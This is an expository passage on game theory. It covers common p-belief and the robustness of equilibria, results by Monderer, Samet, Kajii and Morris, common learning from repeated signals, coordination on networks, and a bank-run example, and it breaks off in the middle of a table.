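Game theorists usually treat the payoffs of a game as common knowledge, but real players are seldom so sure of one another's payoffs and beliefs. Let G be a game with known payoffs, and suppose people actually play an uncertain version of it, with the same players and actions but different payoffs in some states. As before, S is the event that everyone's payoffs are those of G and that each person knows their own. The equilibrium we start from determines how close S must come to common knowledge for people to behave much as they would in G.

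### Payoffs that are nearly common knowledge

Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that common p-belief is close enough if p is near 1. If S is common p-belief with probability close to 1, then for every equilibrium of G, the uncertain game has an approximate equilibrium in which people almost always behave as they do in that equilibrium of G. In an approximate equilibrium, no one could gain more than a small amount by switching at any of their cells.

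The proof uses the same device as the lemma about p-evident events. Let C be the event that S is common p-belief, and require each person to play their part in the equilibrium of G wherever they p-believe C. Only these required choices need checking. A person who p-believes C knows that their own payoffs are those of G, and assigns a probability of at least p to C. Everyone else plays their part whenever C occurs. Switching gains a person nothing if the others play their parts, and otherwise at most W, the difference between the person's highest and lowest payoffs. The expected gain is therefore at most (1−p)W. For the generals with M = 9, W is 10, so at p = 0.99 a general could gain at most 0.1.

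Strict equilibria, in which each person would lose by switching, need no approximation. If an action is strictly best when the others are certain to play their parts, it is still best when they are nearly certain to, so the equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below 1. The lemma then gives an exact equilibrium in which everyone plays their part throughout C. Monderer and Samet's result holds even if people have different priors.

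Other equilibria may remain only as approximate equilibria. Suppose that Ann and Bob each get 1 if both join a venture and 0 otherwise. "Both stay out" is an equilibrium, because neither gains by joining alone. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that Bob enjoys joining for its own sake and will join whatever Ann does, and that only he knows whether he does. If he doesn't, S holds and is common 0.99-belief. But Ann strictly prefers to join, since Bob joins with probability at least 1%. An ordinary Bob expects her to join, so he joins too, and in the only exact equilibrium both always join. But if an ordinary Bob stays out, Ann would gain only 0.01 on average by joining, so staying out is still an approximate equilibrium.

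We measure the possible gain at each cell, which is a stricter test than averaging over all states and suits people who decide after they have received their information. Under the commander's rules for the electronic mail game, Ann attacks even without a confirmation, although she then expects to lose about 4. This happens less than 2% of the time, so she could gain only 0.072, averaged over all states, by staying put in those cases. Judged by that average, the generals are close to equilibrium without anything like common knowledge.

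### Payoffs that are only very probable

A high probability of S does not by itself bring common p-belief for p near 1. The electronic mail game shows this, since the enemy can be almost certainly unprepared without this ever being common ½-belief. For lower thresholds, Kajii and Morris found a connection that holds whatever information people have. If the thresholds pᵢ add up to less than 1, every simple event E satisfies

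P(C^**p** E) ≥ 1 − (1−P(E)) × (1 − min pᵢ) / (1 − Σpᵢ).

For two people with the same threshold r, the fraction is (1−r)/(1−2r). If r is 0.4 and E has probability 0.99, E is common 0.4-belief with probability at least 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.97. The next table gives the guaranteed probability of common r-belief for groups of different sizes when E has probability 0.99.

| Threshold r | Two people | Three people | Four people |
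|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.930 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.970 | none | none |
| 0.49 | 0.745 | none | none |
| 0.5 | none | none | none |

We can derive the two-person bound from the procedure that computes common r-belief by deleting states. Suppose one of Ann's cells drops out because she gives the remaining states a probability below r. The part of the cell that remained until then is less than r/(1−r) times as probable as the part already gone. That earlier part went because of Bob's information, since Ann's cell was still in play, so Bob's cells there have already dropped out and he cannot react to its loss again. Each lost state can therefore contribute to only one further deletion. If E fails with probability ε and the states lost in the end have total probability T, then

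T ≤ ε + T × r/(1−r), so T ≤ ε(1−r)/(1−2r).

At r = 0.4, each loss can cause a further loss two thirds as large, so the total is at most three times the original loss. At r = 1/2, each loss can cause another of the same size, and the total has no limit. In a group of n people, up to n−1 others can react to each lost state, so the thresholds must be below 1/n. Kajii and Morris prove the general formula by linear programming, with the probabilities of the regions deleted at each round as the unknowns, and show that no better bound holds.

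If the thresholds add up to 1 or more, an event can have a probability arbitrarily close to 1 without ever being common **p**-belief. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have a threshold of 1/3. An umpire picks one of them at random and draws a number k, which equals 0, 1, 2, … with probability 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ. He tells k to the person he picked and k + 1 to the other two. Let E be the event that nobody hears 0, which has probability 0.99. Someone who hears 1 was either picked, with k = 1, or not picked, with k = 0. E holds only in the first case, which has a probability of 0.331 given what they heard, so they don't ⅓-believe E. Someone who hears 2 likewise assigns a probability of 0.331 to nobody having heard 0 or 1, so they don't ⅓-believe that everyone ⅓-believes E. The same argument applies to every later number, so E is never common ⅓-belief.

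When E is not simple, the bound is weaker, because the first step from E to everyone's belief in E can already lose probability. For two people with r = 0.4 and P(E) = 0.99, the guaranteed probability falls from 0.97 to 0.90.

The theorem also needs the common prior. In an example from Kajii and Morris, the states are 1, 2, …, 2N. Ann learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the state, and Bob learns which of {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …, {2N} does. Ann's prior makes each odd state 99 times as probable as each even one, and Bob's does the reverse. E is the event that the state is above 2. With N = 1,000, both give E a prior probability of 0.999. But at {2, 3}, Bob is 99% sure that the state is 2, so he gives E a probability of only 0.01. At {3, 4}, Ann is 99% sure that the state is 3, and therefore that Bob gives E this low probability. The same reasoning extends to each later cell in turn, so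 E is not common p-belief at any state for any p above 0.01.

### Robust equilibria

The sum-of-thresholds theorem gives a test for robustness. Kajii and Morris call behaviour in G robust if, whenever S is probable enough, some exact equilibrium of the incomplete-information game has similar overall frequencies of actions, whatever the payoffs are when S fails. If the thresholds in **p** add up to less than 1, then C^**p** S has probability close to 1 whenever S does. If an action profile is also **p**-dominant, some equilibrium has everyone playing it throughout C^**p** S, so the profile is robust.

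For two friends choosing among the three cafés, the thresholds for the first café add up to 2/3. If their payoffs are the usual ones 99% of the time, they have an equilibrium in which they meet there at least 98% of the time, whatever else they learn or suspect. The test is harder to pass in larger groups. If n friends have the same tastes and gain only when all of them meet, the first café passes only if each friend values it more than n−1 times as much as the next best.

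The test also shows why the risk-dominant equilibrium is the robust one when two people have two actions each and both matching pairs are strict equilibria. Suppose that to act, Ann needs confidence q₁ that Bob will act, and Bob needs confidence q₂ that Ann will. To stay out, they need confidence 1−q₁ and 1−q₂, respectively, that the other will stay out. Unless q₁ + q₂ is exactly 1, one of these pairs adds up to less than 1 and the other to more. The equilibrium with the lower sum is risk-dominant, as John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined the term for games with unequal players. It passes the test, whereas an improbable doubt can spread and eliminate the other equilibrium.

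Morris and Shin apply the bound to generals who share every loss. With their threshold of M/(2M+1), the bound becomes 1 − δ(M+1), where δ is the probability that the enemy is prepared. If M is 9 and δ is 0.01, the generals can attack together at least 90% of the time under any communication protocol, including one with endless confirmations. If M is still 9 but δ is 0.1, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

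An equilibrium of G is also robust if it is G's only correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles under which nobody gains by departing from their assigned action when they know only that action. Information can link people's actions in an uncertain game, and Kajii and Morris show that their overall behaviour must be close to a correlated equilibrium of G when S is very probable. If G has only one, their behaviour must be close to that one.

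Matching pennies passes this robustness test. Ann wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they don't, and in the only equilibrium each plays heads half the time. Suppose the state is 0, 1, 2, …, with each number 1% less probable than the one before. Ann learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it, and Bob learns which of {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … does. The payoffs are the usual ones except at 0, where Bob prefers heads whatever Ann does. Because the lower number in each pair is more probable, Ann then plays heads at {0, 1}, Bob tails at {1, 2}, Ann tails at {2, 3}, Bob heads at {3, 4}, and so on. Nobody randomises, but each of the four combinations of heads and tails occurs with probability between 0.246 and 0.254, close to the 0.25 it has in the original equilibrium. Robustness therefore concerns average behaviour, which may differ completely from what people do in any particular state.

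### A unique equilibrium that does not survive

A game's only equilibrium may not be robust, even if it is strict. In Kajii and Morris's "cyclic matching pennies", Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads, tails or a safe action worth 1/4. Ann's opponent is Carol, Carol's is Bob, and Bob's is Ann. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for differing from their opponent, −1 for matching, and 0 if the opponent plays safe.

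Everyone playing safe is the only equilibrium. If Ann sometimes played heads and never tails, Bob would never play heads, so Carol would never play tails. Ann would have no reason to play heads. The same argument holds with heads and tails swapped. If Ann played both, Carol would have to play heads and tails equally often, and Ann would get only 0 from either.

Now let the state be a number 0, 1, 2, …, with the probabilities falling very slowly. Each person's first cell is cut short at a different place, and the later cells contain three numbers each. Carol has a reason of her own to play heads at 0 and 1, and Bob has one to play tails at 0. Everywhere else the payoffs are the usual ones, so S can have any probability below 1. Ann cannot tell 0, 1 and 2 apart, so she gives probability of at least 2/3 to Carol playing heads. Anything above 5/8 makes tails her best choice. Bob, at {1, 2, 3},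 then expects tails from Ann and plays heads, and the reaction passes from one person to the next:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | tails | tails | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails |
| Bob | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails |
| Carol | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails | heads | heads |

Nobody plays safe in any state, however improbable states 0 and 1 are. Allowing approximate equilibria doesn't change this, because each choice is better than the alternatives by at least 1/12. Small changes to the payoffs don't change it either. Playing safe is guaranteed to be a best response only for a player who is at least 3/4 confident that the others will play safe, and three such thresholds add up to far more than 1. Losing the safe equilibrium doesn't hurt the players, because each player's average payoff approaches 1/3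 as the probabilities of 0 and 1 shrink, while playing safe gives only 1/4.

A set of equilibria may be robust even when no single equilibrium is. Morris and Ui (2004), in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, consider two players who each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 2, each gets 1, and if only one does, both get 0. Otherwise one player gets 3 and the other gets 2, and whether their choices match determines who gets 3. Both choosing 2 is the only equilibrium without randomising, but 0 or 1 is a best response for any player who gives probability at least 2/7 to the other choosing 0 or 1. The two players' thresholds of 2/7 add up to less than 1, so the earlier argument works for this pair of actions as it does for a single action. When the payoffs are almost certainly these, some equilibrium has both players almost always choosing 0 or 1, although which of the two they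 choose may depend on their information.

Morris and Ui obtain such results using a generalised potential, a function that assigns numbers to combinations of sets of actions and reflects the players' incentives. Their condition covers both the sum-of-thresholds test and Ui's earlier test for games with an ordinary potential function.

These failures of robustness depend on rich and correlated information. If people's information is independent, Ann can't infer anything about what Bob has learned from what she learns, so one round of deletion is usually enough. For two people with thresholds of 0.9, an event of probability 0.999 is then common 0.9-belief with probability at least 0.98. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives this kind of uncertainty, but they point out that independence leaves no interesting questions about higher-order beliefs.

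A fixed limit on the number of states also preserves every strict equilibrium, because the deletions must soon stop, but S may have to be extremely probable. With two people, six states and thresholds of 0.9, each loss can cause another nine times as large, and the bound on these losses is almost 600,000 times the original doubt. If the number of states can grow as the doubt shrinks, strict equilibria can fail again.

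Rubinstein and others have suggested that people with limited reasoning may act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris propose a different rule of thumb for such people. If someone has publicly announced the payoffs, players should play an efficient or otherwise obvious equilibrium. If not, they should play an action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the fine details of the situation. The rule does not determine what to play in cyclic matching pennies, where Kajii and Morris expect people to try to outguess each other in ways that depend heavily on their information.

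### When two information structures are close

We can also start from a game that already involves uncertainty and ask which small changes in people's information leave its equilibria almost unchanged. For one person the answer is simple. Suppose a share price is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $10, and Ann learns whether it is below $5. If she instead learned whether it was below $5.02, she could follow almost the same plan and lose almost nothing.

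Monderer and Samet (1996), in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, show that closeness for each person separately is not enough in a game. In their example the state is an integer, and integers further from 0 are slightly less probable. Ann cannot tell 2k from 2k + 1, and Bob cannot tell 2k − 1 from 2k. Each can bet on "even" or "odd", which pays 6 if correct and nothing otherwise, or cooperate, which pays 4 each if both do and nothing to someone who does so alone. A bet is worth only about 3 to someone who cannot tell the two numbers apart, so cooperating in every state is an equilibrium.

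Now suppose Ann can distinguish one pair of numbers, 2n and 2n + 1, far from 0. At 2n she bets on "even" and collects 6. At {2n − 1, 2n}, Bob thinks there is about a 50% chance that she will bet, so he expects only about 2 from cooperating and bets too. This gives Ann a reason to bet at the next pair, and so on until cooperation disappears from every state. Even if each may earn up to 0.1 less than a best response would, they cooperate with a probability of at most 0.04, however large n is and however improbable the pair.

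The remedy is to require common belief that the information is similar. Monderer and Samet compare each person's old and new cells at a state, and call them ε-close if at most a fraction ε of each cell lies outside the other. Two information structures are close if, for a small ε, with probability at least 1−ε, everyone's cells are ε-close and this is common (1−ε)-belief. Different versions of common belief, including repeated common p-belief, give the same notion of convergence. In the example, Ann's cells change only at 2n and 2n + 1, but for p near 1 it is never common p-belief that they are unchanged.

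If two information structures are close in this sense, then for every equilibrium under one there is an approximate equilibrium under the other that almost always prescribes the same actions. In the proof, each person keeps the action from an old cell in the similar new one and chooses best responses elsewhere. Monderer and Samet also prove that no weaker notion of closeness is enough for this result. For any two structures that are not close, they construct a game in which people announce what they have learned and earn the full payoff only if all the announcements are appropriate. Everyone can earn the full payoff in equilibrium under the original structure, but payoffs under the other fall well short of it. If gains from deviating are averaged over all states instead of measured at each cell, a weaker form of continuity holds even when only each person's own information is close.

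In a 1998 paper, Kajii and Morris kept people's possible types fixed and varied the common prior instead. They counted two priors as close if they give almost the same probability to every event and if, with high probability, there is common (1−ε)-belief that everyone's conditional beliefs are almost the same under both priors. They conjectured that this is equivalent to Monderer and Samet's closeness once we label people's types suitably, but could not prove it.

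Kambhampati proves the conjecture in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (2025). If two sets of partitions are within a small distance ε in Monderer and Samet's sense, some labelling puts the corresponding priors within ε of each other. Conversely, if some labelling puts the priors within ε, the partitions are within (N+1)ε, where N is the number of people. For two people, a distance of 0.01 between priors means a distance of at most 0.03 between partitions.

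The labelling matters because types have no natural names in a partition model. Suppose Ann at first learns nothing, and a state L has probability 0.01. If she then learns whether L holds, her new cell without L is almost the same as her old one and should keep its label. If we gave that label to {L} instead, a type that was 99% sure L was false would become certain it was true, and two very similar structures would look far apart.

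These results all concern approximate equilibria. As Kambhampati notes, Gensbittel, Peski and Renault proved in 2022 that continuity holds for exact equilibria only if we treat any two different information structures as far apart, however similar they are.

### Conventions with a continuum of choices

So far people have chosen from a finite list of actions. Morris and Shin give an example in which the choice is continuous and even very strong common p-belief is no help to an exact equilibrium. Two generals, now at peace, meet every weekend on a street that runs from 0 to 1. There is an open-air bar at 0 and an indoor restaurant at 1, and each general may turn up at any point between them. The local general, who chooses x, sees the weather. The visitor, who chooses y, has only a forecast, which is wrong with probability ε. Dry and wet weather are equally likely. The payoffs are:

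| | Local general | Visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | −(x−y)² − y | −(x−y)² − x |
| Wet | −(x−y)² + y | −(x−y)² + x |

Both want to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet. If ε is 0.01, the true weather is common 0.99-belief whenever the forecast is right.

Neither general controls the last term in their own payoff, so each does best to stand at the average position they expect of the other. If the visitor goes to y_d after a dry forecast and to y_w after a wet one, the local general's best choices are

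x_d = (1−ε)y_d + εy_w and x_w = εy_d + (1−ε)y_w.

Subtracting the first from the second gives x_w − x_d = (1−2ε)(y_w − y_d). The visitor's best choices give the same equation with x and y exchanged, so in equilibrium

x_w − x_d = (1−2ε)²(x_w − x_d).

If ε is strictly between 0 and 1/2, this is possible only if x_w = x_d, which means the generals must go to the same place whatever the weather. Morris and Shin report that Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson proved the general result in 1996: when people choose from a continuum, a convention can rely only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur.

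When the list of actions is finite, a small doubt usually leaves the best choice unchanged, but on the street, where the generals can stop at any point, every doubt moves it a little. If the visitor goes to 0 or 1 according to the forecast, the local general's best choice in dry weather is 0.01 instead of 0. The visitor then does better by moving slightly inwards too, and each round of revision shrinks the gap between the two meeting places by 2%. The gap takes about 34 rounds to halve, but it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the generals could stop only at points 0.05 apart, the local general would stay at 0, and meeting at the bar or the restaurant according to the weather would be an exact equilibrium.

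The obstacle is also very small in terms of payoffs, since the local general loses only 0.0001 by going to 0 instead of 0.01. If both generals overlook gains of this size, they can keep the convention that follows the weather, which gives them average payoffs of 0.48 and 0.49. Any exact equilibrium gives both an average of 0. The example is consistent with Monderer and Samet's theorem on approximate equilibria, and how much it matters in practice depends on whether people respond to such small advantages.

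Morris and Shin suggest that the need for common knowledge could help philosophers of language explain why shared conventions use much coarser distinctions than speakers can draw, and why many conventions are simple compared with what each person knows. If a convention depended on each person's private information, others would have a reason to depart from it.

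## Whether more information produces common p-belief

A person who decides alone never loses by learning more, because they can ignore what they have learned. In a group, extra information can destroy common p-belief, as Morris shows with two versions of his number example. The state is one of the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and each number is 1% less probable than the one before. E is the event that the number is not 0. If Ann and Bob learn nothing about the number, E is common 0.99-belief at every state.

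Now suppose that Ann learns which of {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the number, and Bob learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … does. Both know the number to within one, but the lower number in each pair is slightly more probable. For any p of 1/2 or more, if E is not common p-belief at the lower number, it is not common p-belief at the higher one either. Ann's and Bob's pairs overlap, so this holds from one pair to the next, and E is never common p-belief.

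This loss can leave both people much worse off. Suppose Ann and Bob can each join a venture. If both join and the number is not 0, each gains 1. Anyone who joins loses 9 if the other stays out or the number is 0. Without information, both join and earn 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 on average. With the information, neither ever joins in equilibrium, so both earn 0. Promising to ignore what they hear would not help, because Ann would break the promise when she heard "0", which would give Bob a reason to break it when he heard "0 or 1", and so on.

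The problem comes from how the two people's information is related. If both heard Bob's messages, E would be common knowledge at every number from 2 upwards.

### Learning from repeated signals

Suppose an unknown parameter has finitely many possible values, and Ann and Bob each receive a private signal about it in every period. Given the parameter, signals from different periods are independent and follow the same distribution, but Ann's and Bob's signals in the same period may be correlated. A person learns the parameter individually if, for every q below 1, the probability that they q-believe its true value approaches 1 as signals accumulate. Ann and Bob *commonly learn* it if, for every q below 1, the probability that its true value is common q-belief also approaches 1.

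Cripps and colleagues introduced this definition, and proved in 2008 that individual learning implies common learning whenever each person has only finitely many possible signals. This is obvious if the signals are public. The proof is also fairly easy if Ann's and Bob's signals are independent given the parameter, as Liang shows. Let F be the event that the parameter has a certain value and that both 0.9-believe this. When F holds, Ann gives the value a probability of at least 0.9. Given that value, she learns nothing about Bob's signals from her own, so after enough periods she gives a probability of at least 0.9 to Bob 0.9-believing it too. She therefore gives F a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so does Bob. This makes F 0.81-evident, and the same argument works with any higher number below 1 in place of 0.9.

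Correlated signals are harder to analyse, because if Ann's signals have been unusual, she has reason to expect that Bob's have been too. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, with equal probability, and shows Ann and Bob each a red or a green light every day. If it is faulty, each of them sees red 90% of the time. If it is sound, both see red with probability 3/8, both see green with probability 3/8, and they see different colours with probability 1/4. Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, uses the sound machine's distribution to illustrate a simpler proof of the theorem.

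After 500 days, Ann has seen red 60% of the time. This is well above the 50% she would expect from a sound machine, but so far below 90% that she is practically certain the machine is sound. On a day when she sees red, Bob sees red with probability 3/4, and on a day when she sees green, he does with probability 1/4. She therefore expects him to have seen red on

0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 55%

of the days. Her signals were ten points away from what a sound machine normally produces, and she expects his to be only five points away. Over 500 days his actual share is unlikely to differ much from her estimate, so she is more than 99% sure that it lies between 40% and 60%.

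The same holds for any share between 40% and 60% that Ann or Bob might see. The event that the machine is sound and both shares are in this range is therefore 0.99-evident. When the machine is sound, this event has a probability above 0.9999, so the machine's soundness is almost certain to be common 0.99-belief.

In general, let λ be the most that changing one person's signal can change the distribution they expect for the other's signal. Here λ is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Cripps shows that if someone's observed frequencies are within ε of the normal ones, they expect the other person's to be within λε. The remaining (1−λ)ε allows for random variation, which shrinks as signals accumulate. This proof requires every pair of signals to have positive probability, so that λ is below 1. The original proof uses Ann's expectation of Bob's expectation of her own signals, and does not need this condition.

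Both proofs rely on the periods being independent. Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2011) later presented a counterexample in which even very simple dependence over time prevents common learning.

### When someone cannot learn everything

In the 2024 paper, Cripps also asks what people commonly learn when nobody's signals distinguish all the possible values. Suppose there are four values, and Ann sees the same signal frequencies under values 1 and 2, while Bob sees the same frequencies under values 1 and 3. If the true value is 2, Bob eventually becomes sure of this, but Ann becomes sure only that it is 1 or 2. If it were 1, Bob could not rule out 3, so they commonly learn only that the value is not 4.

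The answer has the same form as Aumann's account of common knowledge. Each person's signals divide the possible values into cells, and the person cannot tell apart values in the same cell, however long they wait. The people commonly learn only which cell of the meet of these partitions contains the true value. This result requires every pair of signals to have positive probability under every value.

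### Infinitely many signals

Common learning can fail if the number of possible signals is infinite. Liang gives an example in which Ann and Bob may have a new e-mail exchange every night. With probability θ, nobody sends anything. Otherwise Ann's computer starts an exchange like the one in the electronic mail game, and each person sees only how many messages their own computer sent. Each message gets lost with probability 0.1, and θ is either 1/4 or 1/2, with equal probability. Each person learns θ from the share of nights on which their own computer sent nothing. Yet if θ is 1/2, that fact never becomes common q-belief for any q above 10/11.

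To see why, suppose that some event F were q-evident and that, throughout F, both people q-believed that θ is 1/2. If Bob sent nothing on a given night, he assigns a probability of at least 1/11 to Ann having sent one message. Since q is above 10/11, F must contain states in which she did. When the counts are higher, each person assigns a probability of about 0.47 to the other having the higher of the two possible counts. So F must also contain states with arbitrarily high counts for that night.

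Each time we go from Ann's count to Bob's and back to hers, her counts for the other nights fall by at most one. We can therefore raise the count for one night to a very large number, then raise the count for the next night before the first has fallen back to zero, and so on through all the nights. F must then contain a state in which Ann sent messages every night. But in that state she thinks θ is more likely to be 1/4, which contradicts the assumption about F. If the counts had an upper limit, the argument would fail for a large enough number of nights, because an early night's count could return to zero before we had raised the rest.

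Liang adds that common learning does occur if θ can only be 0 or 1, as in the original electronic mail game. Repetition therefore solves the generals' problem if the enemy is prepared either every night or never. Suppose again that messages fail 1% of the time. Even if Ann never receives a reply, she puts the probability that her message was lost on any one night at only 0.503. After four nights, she puts the probability that Bob has received nothing at 0.503⁴, or 0.064, so she can be 93.6% sure that he knows the enemy is unprepared, which is enough when a failed attack loses 9.

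### How fast common learning happens

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) prove in *Learning Efficiency of Multiagent Information Structures* that, with finitely many possible signals, common q-belief in the true value of a parameter takes hold at the same rate as individual learning, even though it imposes endless conditions on people's beliefs about each other. The probability that the true value is not yet common q-belief shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the slowest learner and the two values this person finds hardest to tell apart. Common q-belief cannot come sooner than individual learning, because it requires everyone to q-believe the true value, and its rate is no slower because uncertainty about other people's signals disappears faster than uncertainty about the parameter.

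The working-paper version, *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures* (2022), gives an example in which two people can each invest in one of two projects, only one of which can succeed. An investor pays a cost and earns 1 if both invest in the right project. Each signal points to the right project with probability γ, so a higher γ helps people learn about the projects. The parameter ρ measures how strongly the two people's signals are correlated, and a higher ρ helps them predict each other.

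After only a few signals, either γ or ρ may matter more, depending on the cost and the prior. After many signals, only γ matters, because the general formula implies that each further signal multiplies the chance of lacking common q-belief by about 2√(γ(1−γ)), which is 0.92 for γ = 0.7 and 0.8 for γ = 0.8. Frick and colleagues conclude that when data are plentiful, the way to improve coordination is to give the worst-informed person better information about the projects, since telling people more about each other's signals achieves little.

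### Learning across a network

Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, show that the arrangement of people in a network can prevent coordination even when the set of possible signals is small. Their model is a global game in which people need only their neighbours to join them. Infinitely many people form a connected network, and each has finitely many neighbours. The state is high or low with equal probability, and each person receives a signal that is correct with probability γ, independently of the others given the state. Each person then sees all the signals within distance r.

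Each person chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action is worth α if the state is high and all of the person's neighbours also choose it, and −β otherwise. It is therefore a best response for anyone who assigns probability at least q = β/(α+β) to the state being high and all their neighbours choosing it. As r grows, everyone becomes nearly certain of the state.

Let H be the event that the state is high. Network q-belief is a chain of conditions that passes from neighbour to neighbour. Everyone meets condition 0 automatically. Person i meets condition n on the event

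Cᵢⁿ = Bᵢ^q (H ∩ ⋂ⱼ Cⱼⁿ⁻¹),

where the intersection runs over i's neighbours j. So i must q-believe that the state is high and that all the neighbours meet the condition before. Person i has network q-belief on Cᵢ, the event that i meets every condition. This is a weaker requirement than common q-belief, because at each step people need to consider only their own neighbours.

The proof that network q-belief gives the largest equilibrium resembles the two-person theorem:

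1. The conditions get stricter. Cᵢ¹ lies inside Cᵢ⁰, which contains every state, and by monotonicity each Cᵢⁿ⁺¹ lies inside Cᵢⁿ.
2. At any state in Cᵢ, person i q-believes "H, and all my neighbours meet condition n" for every n. These events shrink as n grows, so by continuity i also q-believes their intersection, which is that H holds and all the neighbours have network q-belief. Conversely, anyone who q-believes this meets every condition.
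3. Suppose everyone takes the risk exactly when they have network q-belief. By step 2, each person then takes it exactly when it is a best response, so this is an equilibrium.
4. In any other equilibrium, let Xᵢ be the event that i takes the risk. Every Xⱼ lies inside Cⱼ⁰. If every Xⱼ lies inside Cⱼⁿ, then i takes the risk only when q-believing that H holds and that all the neighbours meet condition n, so Xᵢ lies inside Cᵢⁿ⁺¹. By induction, Xᵢ lies inside Cᵢ.

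*Network common learning* occurs if, for every q below 1, the probability that a given person has network q-belief when the state is high approaches 1 as r grows. Whether it occurs depends on the shape of the network.

### Failure on a line, success on a grid

Suppose people stand on an endless line, numbered by the integers. If q is above γ, nobody takes the risk, however large r is. Take γ = 0.7 and q = 0.75, and suppose that person 0 has seen only high signals. Person 2r + 1 sees none of the same signals as person 0. The signals person 2r + 1 sees might all be low, in which case that person plays safe. Person 2r sees all but one of those low signals. Given a high state, person 2r thinks there is a 30% chance that the missing signal is low too, in which case person 2r + 1 plays safe. So person 2r gives the favourable case a probability of at most 0.7, which is below q, and plays safe as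 well. The same argument applies to each person back along the line to person 0, who plays safe despite having seen only high signals.

This has the same structure as the electronic mail game, with distance in place of the number of messages. Someone in the middle of 2,001 signals knows all but one of the signals that a neighbour sees, but the remaining signal always has the same chance of being low. This doubt does not become small anywhere on the path to person 0.

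A network has the same weakness if it contains a long enough path on which each step reveals at most m new signals. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that nobody in such a network takes the risky action if the threshold q is above 1 − (1−γ)ᵐ. On a ladder, made of two parallel lines joined by rungs, m is 2, so with γ = 0.7 nobody takes the risky action at thresholds above 0.91. The theorem does not determine what happens at lower thresholds.

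Network common learning succeeds on a two-dimensional grid. Each person sees a diamond of 2r² + 2r + 1 signals, and each neighbour sees 2r + 1 signals that this person does not. The number of these unseen signals grows with r, so the share of them that are high becomes predictable.

However, a simple rule such as "take the risk if at least 60% of the signals you see are high" would not be self-sustaining. Let r be 10, so that Ann sees 221 signals, 21 of which her neighbour Bob does not. Suppose exactly 133 of hers are high, just enough to meet the rule, including all 21 that Bob cannot see. Then 112 of the 200 signals they share are high, so Bob meets the rule only if all 21 of the signals that he sees and Ann does not are high. With γ = 0.7, this has a probability below 0.001 even in a high state.

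Rospuskova and colleagues therefore ask for enough high signals in many regions separately. Their test regions are the areas where the diamonds of some group of people overlap, which on the grid are slanted rectangles. Ann takes the risk only if every test region Q that she can see contains at least

(γ − ε)|Q| − εM

high signals, where |Q| is the number of people in Q, M is the size of a full diamond, and ε is a small positive number. Small regions pass automatically, because this minimum is then negative.

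Suppose Ann meets this rule and considers one of Bob's test regions. The part she can also see is one of her own test regions, so it has passed. Bob's region can fail only if the share of high signals in the unseen part is below γ − ε. A region large enough to fail either has no unseen part or has one whose size grows in proportion to r. In a high state, the chance of so few high signals there falls exponentially with r, while the number of test regions is at most (2r + 1)⁴. So as r grows, Ann becomes nearly certain that all her neighbours meet the rule too. People who meet it are also nearly certain that the state is high, and in a high state almost everyone meets it when r is large.

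The result applies when r is very large. For γ = 0.7 and q = 0.75, people must see signals from about 90,000 steps away for the bounds in the proof to guarantee that the rule is self-sustaining, though the rule may be self-sustaining at much shorter distances. The proof also covers grids with more dimensions and other networks with a similar large-scale shape, but no exact condition separates the networks where the result holds from those where it does not.

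Rospuskova and colleagues contrast their results with a companion paper on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. In that setting, people have no state to learn and only need to break a tie the same way. They can then coordinate on the line, and can even do so better than on the grid.

### Needing a share of the whole population

Burrell and Schoenebeck had already relaxed common belief for social networks, in a game where people decide whether to revolt. Each person cares how many people revolt in the whole population, not whether their own neighbours do. People have much less information in this game, since each sees only their own type and those of their immediate neighbours.

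In one example, a large number of people live on a grid that wraps around at the edges, so everyone has four neighbours. Some people never revolt. The others, called willing, revolt if they are at least 40% sure that half the population will. Two states are equally likely: an anti-government state, in which 80% of people are willing, and a pro-government state, in which 20% are. Call someone a candidate if they are willing and have at least two willing neighbours. Counting themselves, a candidate has seen at least three willing people out of five, and so is at least 80% sure that the state is anti-government. In that state about 78% of people are candidates. So whenever at least half the population are candidates, each candidate is at least nearly 80% sure that this is the case, and it is an equilibrium for all of them to revolt.

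Five observations are enough here because the total number of candidates in a large population is almost certain once the state is known. On the endless line, even thousands of observations are not enough, because each person depends on two particular people. The shape of the network matters much less in the revolt game, where Burrell and Schoenebeck's algorithm finds which revolts are possible using only the number of neighbours each person has.

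### More similar information

Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, find that more highly correlated signals do not always make joint action easier, even if people's information has to fit together for them to act jointly. They examine the claim that depositors who had read the same things on Twitter caused the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, and show that a higher correlation can make a large bank run impossible.

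In a simplified version of their example, Ann and Bob each see a bad, fair or good signal about how much they would gain by leaving their money in the bank. Each withdraws after a bad signal and stays after a good one. After a fair signal, each withdraws if the other is at least 50% likely to withdraw. The table gives the joint probabilities of their signals, in percent, before and after an increase in correlation.

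| | Bob sees bad | Bob sees fair | Bob sees good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees bad | 16 → 24 | 8 → 4 | 6 → 2 |
| Ann sees fair | 8 → 4 | 8 → 8 | 14 → 18 |
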